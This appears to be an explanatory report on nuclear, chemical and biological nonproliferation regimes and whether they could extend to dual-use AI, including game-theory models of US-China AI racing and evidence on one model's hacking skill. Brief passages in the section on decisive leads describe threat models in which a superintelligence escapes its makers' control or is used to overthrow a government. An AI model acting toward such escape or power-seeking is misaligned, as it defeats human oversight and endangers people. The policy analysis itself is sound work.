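# Multilateral Nonproliferation and Whether It Can Extend to Dual-Use AI

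## What nonproliferation is and which institutions carry it out

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop a weapon, or the means to make it, from spreading to more states or groups. Governments have pursued it since the 1940s, mainly against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, through treaties, international inspection agencies, export licences and, where those failed, sanctions or force. In the 2020s some governments and researchers began to ask whether the same methods could keep dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) from spreading.

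### Nonproliferation, arms control and disarmament

Nonproliferation can be confused with arms control and disarmament. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons that the parties already have or could build. For example, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow cut both sides' long-range nuclear arsenals but left each with many weapons. Disarmament means giving weapons up and destroying them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do with all the chemical weapons they hold.

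Usage of the term "nonproliferation" varies. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of past agreements from a Washington think tank, treats it as the type of arms control that denies access to the underlying technology. Landmine bans forbid making or keeping the weapon but don't restrict the technology. Other treaties cap the number of weapons or restrict how armies may use them in war. A cap on missiles requires counting missiles, whereas a nonproliferation treaty has to cover the factories, laboratories and materials from which a weapon could come, most of which belong to ordinary civilian industry.

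A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and uses in weapons or attacks. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power-station fuel can enrich it further, to the level a bomb needs. Phosgene, used as a choking gas in the First World War, is also used in bulk to make plastics. A laboratory that can grow a pathogen to develop a vaccine can also grow it to do harm. An AI model that finds vulnerabilities in a company's software could help the company fix them or help an intruder exploit them.

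Official definitions of "dual-use" vary. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief on AI from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, takes its definition from export-control practice, which covers items, including software, with both civilian and military purposes. It also points to a broader American rule on pathogen research, which covers anything that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The difference matters for AI because many of the misuses that worry governments involve criminals or small groups rather than armies.

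### The treaties and their inspectorates

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 states parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) commit to pursue disarmament, and all parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful ends. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Iran is still a party, though its parliament has drafted several bills to withdraw and is waiting for a decision from the country's leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). The parties review the treaty every five years. Their May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document,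 according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty still binds its members, though for now they cannot agree on how well it is working.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, before the treaty whose compliance it now verifies. It promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. In 2024 the agency applied them in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). Its membership is slightly smaller, so a state can be under safeguards without belonging to the agency. In September 2026 the members approved Timor-Leste, which becomes the 182nd member once it deposits its acceptance, according to the Chinese news site 华声在线's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026). The agency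 cannot punish violators, and its 35-nation board can only report them to the UN Security Council, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for states that already have the weapons, and every member must destroy its stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that destruction and inspects chemical plants. It has 193 member states, more than either the nuclear or the biological treaty. Its founders modelled it on the IAEA, and its enforcement process is similar. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on these weapons, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can ask a state to correct a violation, and it takes especially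 grave and urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, has no inspectorate. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It leaves the ban on their use to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which it reaffirms, and it permits defensive research, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 states parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, while *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 189 as of December 2025. SIPRI's figure is probably better because it names the new members.

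A BWC member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate. According to the Arms Control Association, the Council has never investigated such a complaint. Biological threats now include risks that AI makes possible, as well as attacks on agriculture and materiel. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that any strengthening of the treaty should cover all of these threats.

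### Suppliers and the Security Council

Four supplier groups complement the treaties. These are informal groups of exporting states that agree on common lists of goods to license. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and their parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which grew out of a Cold War export-control body, covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use items. It had 42 participants in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The groups have no inspectors, and each government issues or refuses licences under its own law. A supplier group needs fewer members than a 191-member treaty against acquiring weapons because it has to include only the states that make the goods, rather than nearly every possible buyer.

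The UN Security Council handles violations by states, though not every violation reaches it. The Council has fifteen members and can authorise military action or order trade restrictions, travel bans and asset freezes, which UN member states must carry out. It can also make rules that bind all states. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups, whichever treaties it has signed. Each of the five permanent members can veto any substantive decision, including one to investigate a suspected breach of the BWC. These five are also the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, and they can use the veto to protect themselves and their allies from the system's strongest enforcement powers.

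### What goes into an AI system

An AI model is made from data, algorithms and computing power. The data are enormous quantities of text, code, images or scientific records. The algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Specialised chips supply the computing power, usually called compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips perform. During training, the chips run the data through the model repeatedly, adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time so that its outputs come closer to what the data contain. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

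Some of these ingredients are much easier to control than others. Data, algorithms and weights are files, so copying them is almost free, leaves the owner's version intact and can be done across borders without a customs check. Chips have to be physically moved, and training an advanced model takes thousands of them, according to the Centre for Future Generations. They are connected by special networking equipment in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Such a concentration of hardware is hard to hide, which is why so many proposals for controlling AI start there.

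Chips are still awkward to control. Several American universities own between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type widely used in AI, and use them for harmless academic research. Whether chips are a concern depends on how many someone brings together and for what purpose. A developer can also rent chips over the internet from a cloud company, possibly in another country, so customs records of where the chips went do not show who is using them.

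### The capabilities that governments worry about

Governments have no shared list of the AI capabilities that count as dual-use, though the same few concerns recur. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the phrase "dual-use foundation models" to address help with biological weapons, the exploitation of software flaws, mass deception and self-replication. The European Union's AI Act does not apply the term to models. Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul tied the weapons question to existing law under the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540.

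One concern is that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A model that can guide a chemist or a biologist through a difficult procedure might also guide an untrained person who intends harm. Another concern is military decision support, in which a model sifts intelligence, proposes targets or advises commanders. This use fits poorly under nonproliferation because the great powers already have such tools. The question is how they use them, which is mostly a matter for arms control. CNAS judges a ban on every military application of AI likely infeasible because the technology is so widely available, and sees more promise in rules for particular uses. Even those rules are hard to agree on. An early draft of the 2026 NPT conference document referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but the reference was gone by the fourth revision.

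The third worry is hacking, where the evidence has changed fastest. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations wrote that there was little empirical evidence that the models of the time added much to dual-use risks. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so capable at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to let them secure their software first. Two months later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

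The analysis separates finding a software flaw from exploiting it, two skills that press coverage tends to conflate. An attacker needs both to spot the weak line of code and to work out an input that uses it to cause a crash or take control of the machine. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of that skill, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar jump, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, where every other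 model had failed each time.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This rise may not reflect a better model, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and a search on that budget with older models might have found many of the same flaws. The one hard test case supports this possibility. The volunteers who maintain curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. A start-up, AISLE, says that even some small models whose weights anyone may download can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that has already been publicised is easier than discovering it, so this is limited evidence,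 but it does suggest that the skill was never confined to one company's best model.

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend may be the most important number for nonproliferation. If the trend holds, an ordinary frontier model would match Mythos Preview before the end of 2026. Holding back one model gives defenders time to repair their software, but it does not keep the capability scarce the way the difficulty of enriching uranium has kept nuclear bombs scarce.

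### Matter and copies

Much of the nuclear system depends on the things it controls being physical. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal it and come back to check that it is still there. Exporters can refuse to ship a centrifuge. AI chips share some of these features, but model weights share almost none. Someone can steal weights by copying them, which leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice.

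Some parts of the system, however, do not depend on measuring physical material. About 190 states have accepted a ban on biological weapons, even though a pathogen can be regrown from a tiny sample and people can carry the knowledge of how to do it in their heads. It is unclear whether that ban restrains anyone without inspectors. The promises states exchange, prohibitions based on an item's intended use, and the Security Council's power to impose sanctions could all in principle apply to something that exists only as a file. The question for AI is which parts of the nonproliferation system work only when the item they control is scarce, bulky and hard to make.

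## Why states agree to give up a weapon

Under the NPT, more than 180 states have promised never to own nuclear weapons, while five others keep theirs. The majority made that promise in return for something, and this unequal bargain is the longest-running example of such an exchange. A treaty restraining AI would also have to give states a reason to join.

### The bargain, article by article

Article I of the treaty bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states "in any way" to get them (Gibbons 2021). In Article II, all the other members promise never to make or accept such weapons, or to seek help in making them. The treaty sorts states into these two groups by date. According to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of how the treaty came about, the official list of nuclear powers closed on 1 January 1967. China made the list because it had tested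 a bomb in 1964. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards, while the five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Article IV recognises an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange the technology. This was valuable to a country that wanted nuclear power stations in 1968. Members could also legally build much of what a weapons programme needs, as long as inspectors could see it.

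In return, the five accepted Article VI, which commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or warhead limit, and no inspectors check compliance. A nuclear state that neglects disarmament risks little more than criticism, while a non-nuclear state can be referred to the Security Council for breaking its promise.

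The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the non-nuclear states some leverage because they could threaten not to renew it. They lost that leverage in 1995. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of American policy at that year's conference, describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of states and made the treaty permanent without conditions.

### Why the bargain held

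One explanation is that most members prefer a region where nobody has the bomb to one where everybody does, and worry only that the others will cheat. Argentina and Brazil, for example, ran rival nuclear programmes for years, then opened their facilities to each other's inspectors and later joined the NPT. On this view, the treaty works mainly by reassurance. Inspections let each state confirm that its neighbours are not building weapons, so it can safely refrain too.

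Other states held back from building nuclear weapons because an ally promised to defend them. West Germany and South Korea, both on the front line of the Cold War, are common examples. In a review in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Hal Brands asks how much of this restraint was due to the promise and how much to the American troops on the ground, who made it believable.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that nonproliferation depended on cooperation between the superpowers. In their account, a few states will want the bomb whatever their neighbours do, and someone has to coerce them into giving it up. Neither superpower would take on that burden alone, partly because the other could take advantage, so Washington and Moscow had to act together. They could manage it only because most states complied willingly, which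 left few to coerce. Coe and Vaynman attribute the two enemies' willingness to cooperate to their experience with allies that had acquired the bomb. France became harder for Washington to manage, and China broke with Moscow. The evidence comes from the treaty's negotiation and from a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, thinks this account isolates proliferation from the rest of the Cold War. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which pushed both sides to stabilise their rivalry, and to Moscow's fear of a nuclear West Germany. He also argues that broader strategy took priority whenever it conflicted with nonproliferation. Pakistan's programme supports this argument. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, explaining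 that the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

Coe and Vaynman's explanation still seems the most useful, because it accounts for both the many willing members and the few unwilling ones. Its weakness is what happens when the enforcers stop cooperating. Julia Macdonald, also writing in the forum, asked whether the United States could sustain enforcement alone and whether China would want to help. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023) argues that American nonproliferation policy is already becoming less effective. A January 2026 Quincy Institute brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole system.

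### How much difference the treaty made

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Nine countries have the bomb now, although more than thirty have explored the option. This outcome is much better than Kennedy feared, but that does not show that the Nonproliferation Treaty caused it. His figure was a warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, and it counted countries that could build a bomb, some of which may never have wanted one.

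CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty in half a century, and that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Optimists say the treaty works because it gives states better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and because it strengthens people inside each country who oppose a weapons programme.

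The main objection is that states may sign because they have already decided against the bomb. Members would then show more restraint than non-members even if the treaty did nothing, and comparing the two groups would measure only the members' original intentions.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from the preferences that led states to join it. They compared whether states inside and outside the treaty pursued nuclear weapons over time, and estimated states' preferences from their wider record of treaty commitments. A state that readily accepts such commitments was probably likely to join the NPT anyway, so the useful comparison is between states with similar inclinations, only some of which had ratified. Ratification was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

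This evidence is good but not conclusive. A government's record on other treaties may reveal little about whether it secretly wants a particular weapon. Almost every state has joined the NPT, which leaves few outsiders to compare with the members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen quantitative studies have reached varying results, and questions whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect. Coe and Vaynman's theory also suggests that if the superpowers coerced states that stayed out, comparing members with non-members would understate the system's effect, because it restrained both. The treaty probably slowed proliferation, but nobody can say with confidence how many states it kept from acquiring nuclear weapons.

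### The 2026 conference and the end of New START

The review conferences show how members view the bargain, because every state must accept the final document. In 2015 the United States blocked the document because of a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

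The third failure came after talks in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that on the first day the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice presidents, a largely ceremonial post. American and Israeli forces had attacked Iran's safeguarded nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Each side wanted the conference to condemn the other.

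The president of the conference, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to draft a text that avoided such disputes. His first draft was 13 pages long and his last was eight. The United Nations counts four versions, but Flatoff and Kimball count five, probably because they include the initial text. Later drafts omitted references to North Korea's weapons and to safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. European states, Japan and South Korea were unhappy about those cuts.

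The one remaining sentence about Iran, in paragraph 15, stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It was in brackets because members still disagreed about it. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and wanted the earlier language on the attacks restored. Viet concluded that he had no consensus and never put the document forward, so formally no state blocked it. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to accept the text and that Iran had held the other members hostage. He proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process separately. Japan supported him, but Russia and China objected and the proposal failed.

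Many members would have disliked the document even without the dispute over Iran. The final draft omitted earlier references to no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to New START and the urgency of disarmament. It also omitted the principle that making the treaty permanent did not entitle the five nuclear states to keep their weapons permanently. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that the five would not accept even a call to negotiate on disarmament, which Article VI already requires of them. The text called for "constructive dialogue" instead. Ireland, writing for a coalition that includes Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained that the nuclear states had shown less flexibility than the others. The majority kept language supporting the treaty that bans nuclear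 tests, despite American opposition.

The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about Iran, Ukraine and each other's arsenals, yet Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Great powers can evidently still collude to protect their own position, but it is less clear that they will keep sharing the work of restraining others.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. Russia proposed that both keep to the old limits for another year. The United States wanted talks that would include China, whose disarmament chief told the conference that this was an attempt to shift responsibility onto others. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that none of the NPT's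 five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its obligations under Article VI. That article requires negotiations rather than any particular limit, so New START's expiry does not by itself breach it, but the absence of any negotiations is harder to defend.

A failed conference changes very little in law. The treaty's obligations remain, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, said at a press conference after the closing session. The treaty needs no renewal because of the 1995 decision, and inspections continue under each state's own agreement with the IAEA. Members lost a shared statement of how the treaty is working and some modest new steps, including time set aside at the next review, in 2031, to question the nuclear states about their own reports. The greater risk is political. The treaty lets a member withdraw at three months' notice, and Nakamitsu warned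 the five nuclear states that it is wrong to assume others will keep their promises if the five do not.

### When restraint pays in AI

When the NPT was negotiated, both superpowers wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. With AI, the United States and China would first have to restrain themselves, and many people doubt that they can. Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium* describes the usual objection to a pause, which is that each country would do better by racing no matter what the other did. A simple model of the payoffs can show when this is true.

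*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a careful pace and a faster one with less effort on safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either races, both lose *c*, which accounts for dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

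Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Suppose also that a careful country facing a racer has a one-in-five chance of winning, and that racing costs both sides 10. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| US races | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 74 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and 26 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 50, although both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint would not last because each side gains by breaking it.

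Now suppose that the shared cost of racing is 40 rather than 10:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 60, 60 | -4, 44 |
| US races | 44, -4 | 20, 20 |

If its rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too, getting 60 rather than 44. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, getting 20 rather than -4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI competition between the two countries to this kind of game, called a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone.

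The two games differ in whether the shared cost *c* is larger than the expected gain from racing against a careful rival. That gain is (0.5 - *x*)(*A* - *B*), which is 24 in both examples. Restraint can hold when *c* is larger. A greater danger raises *c*, while a lead that does not last reduces the gain. If second place were worth 80 instead of 20, because the loser soon caught up, the gain from racing would fall to 6, and even a cost of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. Lasting dominance increases the gain by making second place nearly worthless.

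Stability also requires each side to believe that the other is holding back. In this model, a country should restrain itself when the probability that its rival is doing so exceeds the gain from racing divided by the shared cost. In the second table, that is 24 divided by 40, or 60%. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use more optimistic payoffs: 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the country left behind. A one-in-nine chance that the rival is complying would then be enough, which is why they argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work. The required confidence depends heavily on the size of the danger, which is what governments disagree about most.

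Repeated play supports restraint less in a race to AGI than in ordinary rivalries, where countries can keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate later. AGI might arrive only once and end the game, so the threat weakens as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues also count the profits that countries earn before AGI arrives. Under the payoffs in the first table, if each country sticks to one strategy and each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, restraint holds only if it earns about 1.6 points more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 14 points more. Since customers tend to pay for the newest models, restraint may well earn less than racing.

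### Does a decisive lead make restraint irrational?

The formula suggests that racing makes sense if the winner would dominate the world, but Katzke and Futerman argue that this prospect is a reason not to race. Their paper concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. They assume for the sake of argument that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage.

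They reason that such an advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a rival that saw it coming might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. A system able to overpower a nuclear state could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. Each of these dangers grows with the size of the advantage, so in the model's terms *c* rises with *A*. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, which they list as a limitation of their model.

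Patell and Guest (2026) add in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries may be more likely to take extreme preventive action if they perceive American AI as a severe threat, even if the American advantage is not real. The paper suggests that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others.

The argument is strong when both governments share its premises, but weaker if one of them believes it can keep control of the system and finish before anyone reacts. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, an American government that saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China would build one if America held back, might choose to go ahead. Past leads give some reason to doubt that being ahead would bring dominance. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and Claude Mythos Preview's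 lead over the trend in hacking was about seven months. Supporters of racing would answer that AI that speeds up AI research could turn a few months' lead into a permanent one, and neither example rules this out.

Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Their model supports this only if both governments see the shared danger as greater than the gain from racing. If China rated the danger at 10 and the United States rated it at 40, China would race regardless, and the United States would then do better by racing too. Even when both see the danger, racing remains a rational response to a rival that races. Their case therefore depends on the companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they argue that states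 can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concludes more cautiously that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly are probably right that restraint can be rational, but two suspicious governments may still not choose it.

The gap between the two countries also matters. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes most sense when rivals are close, because both would then get the technology at about the same time, preserving the balance of power. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and wants Washington to use the threat of trade restrictions to obtain a mutual one. China Books Review's *Before parity* is more pessimistic and predicts,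 based on Soviet behaviour in the nuclear age, that there will be no credible talks on control until China has comparable capabilities. If so, a leading country that waits until its advantage is secure before negotiating may find its rival has no reason to sign.

### What AI leaders could offer other states

A deal between the United States and China would leave out every other country. Those countries would want something in return for giving up training frontier models or opening their data centres to inspectors.

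The nearest equivalent to Article IV is access to AI for civilian use. The leading AI states could guarantee other states cheap online access to advanced models without handing over the weights, much as a nuclear supplier can sell reactor fuel without selling the enrichment plant. Hospitals and ministries would get most of the benefit, and no government would gain a model whose safeguards it could remove. But the supplier could cut off access during a dispute, so a government might reasonably want a legal right to the service. The offer is also worth less if a state can download a nearly equivalent open-weight model for free.

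Chips and data centres would be a more generous incentive but a riskier one, because a country could use them to train a forbidden model as well as to run its own services. Nuclear cooperation has the same problem. Several of the studies that CSIS reviews treat the sharing of sensitive nuclear technology as a factor in proliferation.

Security may be more persuasive. Many non-nuclear states relied on an ally's protection, and the AI equivalent could be early access to defensive tools. *Before parity* proposes that when a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, its developer's country should observe a "defensive catch-up period". The proposal concerns the United States and China, but smaller countries also have hospitals and power grids to protect, so they have as much reason to want such a period. The leading countries would have to share information about the new model's abilities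 during that period, which could help attackers.

None of these offers would answer the complaint that non-nuclear states make about Article VI. If two countries kept the most capable models and asked everyone else to stay behind, the others would ask what the two were giving up. The two could easily sign a general promise to negotiate and, judging by the NPT, could easily put off keeping it. There are two alternatives, though either would give the leaders less reason to sign. The agreement could set limits on the leaders from the start, with dates and a way to check compliance. Or it could expire unless its members renewed it, which would let the other members keep the kind of leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995.

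## Defining what is controlled

Any limit, whether on the leading countries or on those behind them, has to specify what it covers. The nuclear treaty names a material. The chemical treaty uses lists, and both it and the biological treaty define their scope partly by purpose.

### Material, lists and purpose

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, weapon designers prefer about 90%, and the IAEA classes anything at 20% or more as highly enriched. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

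The definition has lasted because a weapon still needs the material, however much centrifuges improve. The quantities are easier to dispute. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could use much less than the IAEA's figure.

The legal definition does not cover the other parts of a bomb, and a state can study detonators and warhead designs without touching any uranium. The definition also leaves out a few unusual materials, such as neptunium-237, which could in principle fuel a weapon and which the IAEA monitors under separate voluntary arrangements.

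The CWC lists the chemicals it controls in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no civilian use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene, and governments must declare to the OPCW any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one in a year. Lists are convenient because a chemist or customs officer can look up whether a compound is controlled.

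The schedules also have obvious gaps. Chlorine is on none of them, since waterworks everywhere use it. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

The attack was still illegal, because the CWC's ban does not depend on the schedules. The treaty treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and adds that the types and quantities must fit those purposes. This rule, which bans any item held for a forbidden purpose, is called the general purpose criterion. It allows chlorine in a water-treatment plant but not in a bomb, and it covers poisons that have not been invented yet. The BWC has a similar rule for pathogens and toxins, and it has no list.

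The criterion's weakness is that violations can be hard to prove. Ten tonnes of a nerve agent would be hard to explain as medical research, but a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory might each keep a small vial of anthrax. The CWC handles this by using the schedules to determine which plants governments must declare and inspectors may routinely visit, and the criterion to determine what is forbidden. The BWC has only the criterion, so its ban is very broad, but it has no list of specific items to count.

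### The first change to the schedules

Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. One of those chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, made the programme public in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. The agents were still not on the schedules in March 2018, when someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The criterion already banned that use, but no member had to declare the chemicals.

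The CWC has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal's arrival. If the Council favours the change and no member objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved. Otherwise the full conference of members decides. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the members.

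The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018, and the Council endorsed the proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. Russia, which denied any part in the poisoning, had proposed its own additions, and the Council agreed to these only after Russia narrowed them. The full conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. Four new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the poisoning. They were the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997.

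That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on the schedules. The schedules were out of date again less than three months after the update, even though the new entries described whole families of compounds.

### Why lists fall behind

Chemistry is a fairly slow-moving field. Nelson (2022), in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*, an article on the website Lawfare, argues that the method is failing for technologies that move faster. States have traditionally dealt with a loophole by adding an item to a list or by creating another body to cover the gap. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began this way, after India's 1974 test. (Nelson attributes the overhaul of the group's list in the early 1990s to Iran's purchases, though most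 histories point to Iraq, whose secret programme inspectors uncovered in 1991.)

Three developments now work against this remedy. New technologies arrive faster than the committees of diplomats and engineers can list them. More of them are digital, so an engineer can export by email, for example, the design file a 3D printer needs to make a centrifuge component. Speed and digitisation together spread the technology widely, which lets states keep the means to build a weapon in reserve without openly having a programme. Nelson (2019), in *Innovation Acceleration, Digitization, and the Arms Control Imperative*, warned that these trends could produce a new generation of proliferation problems. NTI (2025) also notes how much innovation can now be transmitted electronically, and compares the 50 years the telephone took to reach 50 million users with less than two months for ChatGPT.

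The case closest to AI is hacking software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the four supplier groups, added tools for penetrating networks to its control list, hoping to keep them from repressive governments. The wording also covered tools that security teams use to monitor and patch their own systems. Companies objected that the rule would stop them from sharing information about threats and from paying researchers abroad to report flaws. The group revised the text in 2017, and the United States did not issue its own version of the rule until 2021. A rule covering AI models that find software flaws would likewise restrict defensive work.

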